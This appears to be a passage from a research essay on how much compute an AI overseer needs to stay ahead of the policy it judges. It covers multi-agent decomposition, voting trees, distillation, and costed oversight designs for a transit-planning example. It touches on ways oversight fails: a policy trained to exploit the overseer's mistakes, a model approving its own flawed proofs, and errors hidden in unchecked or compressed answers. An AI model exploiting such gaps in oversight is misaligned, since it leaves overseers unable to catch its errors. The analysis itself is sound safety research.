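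Systems that design their own team of agents have done especially badly. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin et al., 2026) tested six of them against a majority vote over five answers. The vote usually won, often at less than a tenth of the cost, and many of the agents had redundant roles. Whether splitting the work helps can also depend on the model. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs and proves them correct, splitting the work into subgoals clearly beat a single sequential agent with Gemini 3, but lost to it with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models.

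Comparing systems at equal token counts is slightly unfair to the split systems. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that each new token has to attend to all the text before it. In a 100,000-token chain, the average token attends to 50,000 others, but in ten separate calls of 10,000 tokens it attends to 5,000. The ten calls therefore need a tenth of the compute for attention, though the rest of the network uses as much compute per token as before.

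### Where splitting wins

Splitting a task helps when its parts are independent or when the whole is too long to consider at once. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, under the same limit on total iterations. On financial research, a team with a central coordinator scored 63.1% on average, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because its members could look into different sources at the same time.

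On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent, and the worst kind scored 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for the single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed the stones, while a team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check an inventory everyone could already see. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

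Jwalapuram and colleagues built a test suited to decomposition, in which a model must calculate several investors' profits from long tables of share prices. The automatically designed teams lost to voting here too, but a system that experts designed for the task raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5%. Part of the gain came from ordinary code, which coordinated the agents and made the final comparison.

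Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, offer a model that fits both sets of results. A task is a chain of steps, and the chance of failing at a step grows with the amount of text in view. A fresh agent that starts from a short summary has less to read, but every handoff may lose something. In their illustration, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. With $c$ tokens in view, a step adds a loss of

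$$g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005\,c$$

and each handoff adds a loss of 0.02 and a 300-token summary. The chance of getting the whole ledger right is $e^{-\text{total loss}}$. With these numbers, handing over to a fresh agent every five steps gives the following:

| Transactions | One agent throughout | Fresh agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
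| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen chose these values to be plausible. They then measured the two kinds of loss on a real ledger task with one model and predicted that splitting would start to win at 10 steps. Splitting won at all three lengths they tried (20, 50 and 100 steps), and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time.

The extreme case is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). A system that fails on 1% of steps lasts only about 100 steps on average. The paper's system completed more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error by making separate calls for each step and taking a vote. Decomposition also helps with long inputs. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model that called itself on parts of its input beat the same model reading everything at once, at a comparable or lower average cost, and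 could handle inputs of over 10 million tokens.

A slow policy can already split the problem within its chain of thought, which weakens one argument for a decomposing overseer. But another argument gets stronger, because an overseer that has to inspect a 10-million-token episode can't read it in one pass.

How the overseer divides the evidence matters a lot. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model different parts of the evidence about four candidates. After a debate, they picked the right candidate 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One call with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, while the debate used 23,604. On 94% of the items, at least one copy failed to mention some of the evidence that only it had. A larger model might share more, but any overseer that divides a transit design among separate calls risks missing a flaw that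 is visible only when two parts are compared.

### How far ahead extra compute puts the overseer

A simple model gives the size of the capability margin. Suppose a system's score rises by $b$ points whenever its compute grows tenfold:

$$S(C) = a + b\log_{10} C$$

If the policy uses $P$ and the overseer uses $kP$, the overseer leads by

$$S(kP) - S(P) = b\log_{10} k$$

The lead does not depend on $P$, so it is the same whether the policy writes 1,000 tokens or 10 million, provided the overseer's compute grows in proportion. An overseer with ten times the policy's compute leads by $b$ points, and one with a hundred times leads by $2b$. The 156-node tree with full-length reasoning at every node gives a lead of about $2.2b$. Ord read OpenAI's chart for o1 as showing about 30 points per factor of ten in compute. At that rate, an overseer with ten times the policy's compute would lead by about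 30 points.

The gains from longer chains have to shrink eventually. In Tran and Kiela's averages, a chain with 5,000 tokens beats one with 500 by 3.7 points, but a chain with 10,000 beats one with 1,000 by only 0.8. Their questions depend heavily on knowing facts, which longer thinking can't supply, so the gains may continue further on other tasks.

To see how flattening returns affect the overseer's lead, suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves the errors that more thinking can remove. A policy with 20 points of removable error trails an overseer with ten times its compute by 10 points. If both use ten times as much compute, the policy has 10 points left and trails by 5. After another tenfold increase, the overseer is using a hundred times its original compute and leads by 2.5 points, a quarter of its original lead.

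The formula also assumes that the overseer uses its compute as well as one long chain would, that skill at solving carries over fully to judging, and that the policy doesn't adapt to the overseer. Relaxing these assumptions gives

$$\text{lead} = b\log_{10} k - d + v - t$$

Here $d$ is what the overseer loses by splitting the work, $v$ is how much easier judging is than solving, and $t$ is what the policy gains by training against the overseer's mistakes. All three are measured in points. With $b = 10$ and $d = 4.2$, the average in the audit, an overseer that splits the work needs 2.6 times the policy's compute to match the policy.

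The value of $v$ depends on the task and can be negative. It is high for factoring a large number and was low for the proof generator in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which tended to approve its own flawed proofs. Nobody seems to have measured $t$, which may be the largest term, since training gives the policy millions of episodes to find those mistakes.

An overseer that gets its extra compute from many short votes follows a different rule. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, describe a call's skill by its *bias* $\mu$, where the call is right with probability $(1+\mu)/2$. If $\mu$ is small and errors are independent, a majority of three has a bias of $1.5\mu$. Copies of one model share many errors, however, so suppose that with probability $\rho$ all three are right or wrong together. Suppose also that passing a verdict upwards preserves only a fraction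 $\gamma$ of the bias. Each layer of a tree of votes then multiplies the bias by

$$\alpha = \gamma\,\big[\,1.5\,(1-\rho) + \rho\,\big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.5$, $\alpha$ is 1.125 and the tree improves on a single call. If $\rho$ rises to 0.8, $\alpha$ falls to 0.99, and each added layer moves the verdict slightly closer to chance. Each layer also triples the compute, so even at $\rho = 0.5$ the tree does worse than one long-thinking call if tripling that call's compute would raise its bias by more than 12.5%. Liu and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations, but $\rho$ is easy to estimate from a set of judgements whose right answers are known.

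### Distilling long reasoning into short

A developer can also restore the overseer's compute advantage by making the policy fast again. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord presents one way to do this as iterated distillation and amplification for language models. It starts with a model that answers at once, such as GPT-4o, and amplifies it by letting it reason at length, as o1 does. A new model then learns to give the amplified model's final answers without writing out the reasoning, and the cycle repeats.

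Ord's precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which ran the cycle for 40 days and 29 million games. It stopped improving when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the results of its own search. Distillation still left the network without search 2,130 Elo points behind the version with it. Ord warns that the cycle may work less well for language models. It could level off early, need ever larger models to hold what each round adds, take too long, or require years of engineering.

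He is interested in how quickly such a loop could raise capabilities. AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of real games, but a transit designer would be learning from its predecessor's conclusions, including the wrong ones. The safety argument in ALBA would also still depend on its first lemma, that an aligned agent stays aligned when it thinks for longer.

Distillation has an awkward consequence for the capability margin. Suppose the old model leads its own quick answers by $b\log_{10}k$ points when it reasons at length, and the new model learns to reproduce a fraction $\varphi$ of that lead in a quick answer. Then

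$$\text{progress} = \varphi\, b\log_{10}k, \qquad \text{margin} = (1-\varphi)\, b\log_{10}k$$

With a lead of 10 points and $\varphi = 0.7$, the new policy is 7 points better than the old quick one, and the old model reasoning at length is 3 points better than the new policy. If distillation were perfect, the overseer would have no margin. Hubinger notes that a model could become stronger than the system it imitates by compressing what that system does, and that this compression is necessary for the training to be practical. If the model does become stronger, $\varphi$ is above 1 and the margin is negative.

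The developer could instead use the new model as the overseer and let it reason at length. If distillation has raised the model's score by 7 points at every reasoning length, this restores the full 10-point margin. But training a model to answer briefly may make it worse at using a long chain of thought.

Another objection is that the policy won't stay fast. Reinforcement learning in the next round may lengthen the episodes again, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Suppose distillation cuts episode length tenfold and the following round of training multiplies it by 20. Episodes then double in length each round. After ten rounds they are 1,024 times as long, and an overseer that uses a fixed multiple of the policy's compute needs 1,024 times as much compute too.

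A cap on length prevents this but loses whatever the extra reasoning would have achieved. Epoch AI found that a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year, which suggests that compression works on tasks models have already mastered, but new training concentrates on harder tasks.

### Four ways to oversee a transit designer

This example applies four choices to the same task. A policy designs transit systems and writes 100,000 tokens per episode. Developers test it on cases with known problems, where it scores 60. Its score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the relationship between compute and score is the same for judging as for solving. The run has 1 million episodes, so the policy alone writes 100 billion tokens, which cost $50,000 at 50 cents per million. The example leaves out reading and weight updates.

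| Choice | Tokens for the whole run | Cost | Overseer's lead | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten full-length policy calls judge every episode | 1.1 trillion | $550,000 | 10 points | The calls share a blind spot, or the flaw lies between their subquestions |
| A distilled policy writes 10,000 tokens, and the old one judges it with 100,000 | 120 billion | $60,000 | 3 points | The policy inherits errors or grows slow again |
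| The policy trains end to end, and ten full-length calls judge 10% of episodes | 200 billion | $100,000 | 10 points, on a tenth of episodes | Flaws spread through the unchecked episodes |
| A 10,000-token overseer judges every episode | 110 billion | $55,000 | −10 points | The policy finds flaws that the overseer can't |

The distilled policy is assumed to score 57, which is 7 points more than the original would score with 10,000 tokens. Its total includes 10 billion tokens for the 100,000 long examples it learns from.

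Hubinger distinguishes training competitiveness (whether a developer can afford the training) from performance competitiveness (whether the finished system performs as well as competing systems). This distinction helps show what a developer gives up with each choice.

**Full policy calls** harm training competitiveness almost exclusively. If training the policy alone would take four weeks on the developer's hardware, training it with full policy calls takes 44 weeks. The finished policy can still use 100,000 tokens per answer, so its performance needn't suffer.

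Suppose the policy submits a design whose ridership model counts passengers twice when they change lines. A call that rebuilds the forecast from the raw counts has as much compute as the policy had, and should have a good chance of catching the error. But if one call checks the passengers on each line and another checks the transfers, each may find no error in its own part. If splitting also loses 4 points, the lead falls from 10 to 6. Before using ten calls, the developer should compare them with a single call of a million tokens.

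**Distillation** takes little compute in training, but it makes performance competitiveness harder to achieve. The finished policy scores 57, while a rival that thinks for 100,000 tokens scores 60 and one that thinks for a million scores 70. Users could let the distilled policy think for longer, but they would then be relying on behaviour that no overseer judged in training.

Short answers save a lot of compute when the model is deployed. By Ord's rough arithmetic, a model trained on $10^{13}$ tokens has used as much compute on answers as on pre-training once it has written another $10^{13}$ tokens, which is 100 million answers of 100,000 tokens each or a billion of 10,000. But the double count is harder to see in a short answer, because the policy may have learned to make it without writing out the step where it happens. The old model has to rebuild the forecast to find the error, and may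 make the same mistake.

**Judging a sample** doubles the training compute, so the run takes eight weeks, and largely doesn't affect performance. Hubinger points out that imitating a tree of people can't match advanced AI if hard tasks need flashes of insight that the tree can't reproduce. A policy trained end to end doesn't have this limit, because the decomposition is only used to judge the policy's ideas.

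With the same amount of compute, the developer could use 100 calls on 1% of episodes and raise the lead to 20 points. If oversight may use as much compute as the policy, the lead is $b\log_{10}(1/f)$, where $f$ is the share of episodes checked. Each further 10 points of lead means checking a tenth as many episodes. The overseer would probably find the double count in a design it examined. Whether the policy drops the habit depends on the reward in the other episodes, where a learned reward model may not have been trained on any examples of the mistake.

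**The cheaper overseer** is the most competitive option in both senses, because the run takes only about three days longer than with no overseer. Its weakness is safety, because the overseer has a lead only if judging is more than 10 points easier than designing, even before the policy adapts. That may be true of the construction budget, which is a matter of addition. It is unlikely for the ridership model unless a debate opponent points to the transfers, in which case the opponent's compute must be counted too.

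The ranking depends on $b$. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points, as it did for o1 on competition mathematics, the ten-call overseers lead by 30 and the lowest-compute one trails by 30. If it adds only 0.8, as in Tran and Kiela's results at their largest budget, the gain from ten full-length calls and the loss from the lowest-compute overseer are both under a point. Flat returns therefore make the highest-compute choice hard to justify and the lowest-compute one easier to accept. A developer can measure $b$ before the run by testing the same model at several compute budgets on a set of designs with planted flaws.

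Distillation and sampling also combine well. If the overseer judges 1% of the distilled policy's episodes, using ten full-length calls to the old model for each, it scores 70 against the policy's 57. The whole run, including the examples for distillation, takes 30 billion tokens and costs $15,000, less than a third of what the original policy costs with no oversight. This saving lasts only as long as the policy keeps to 10,000 tokens per episode.
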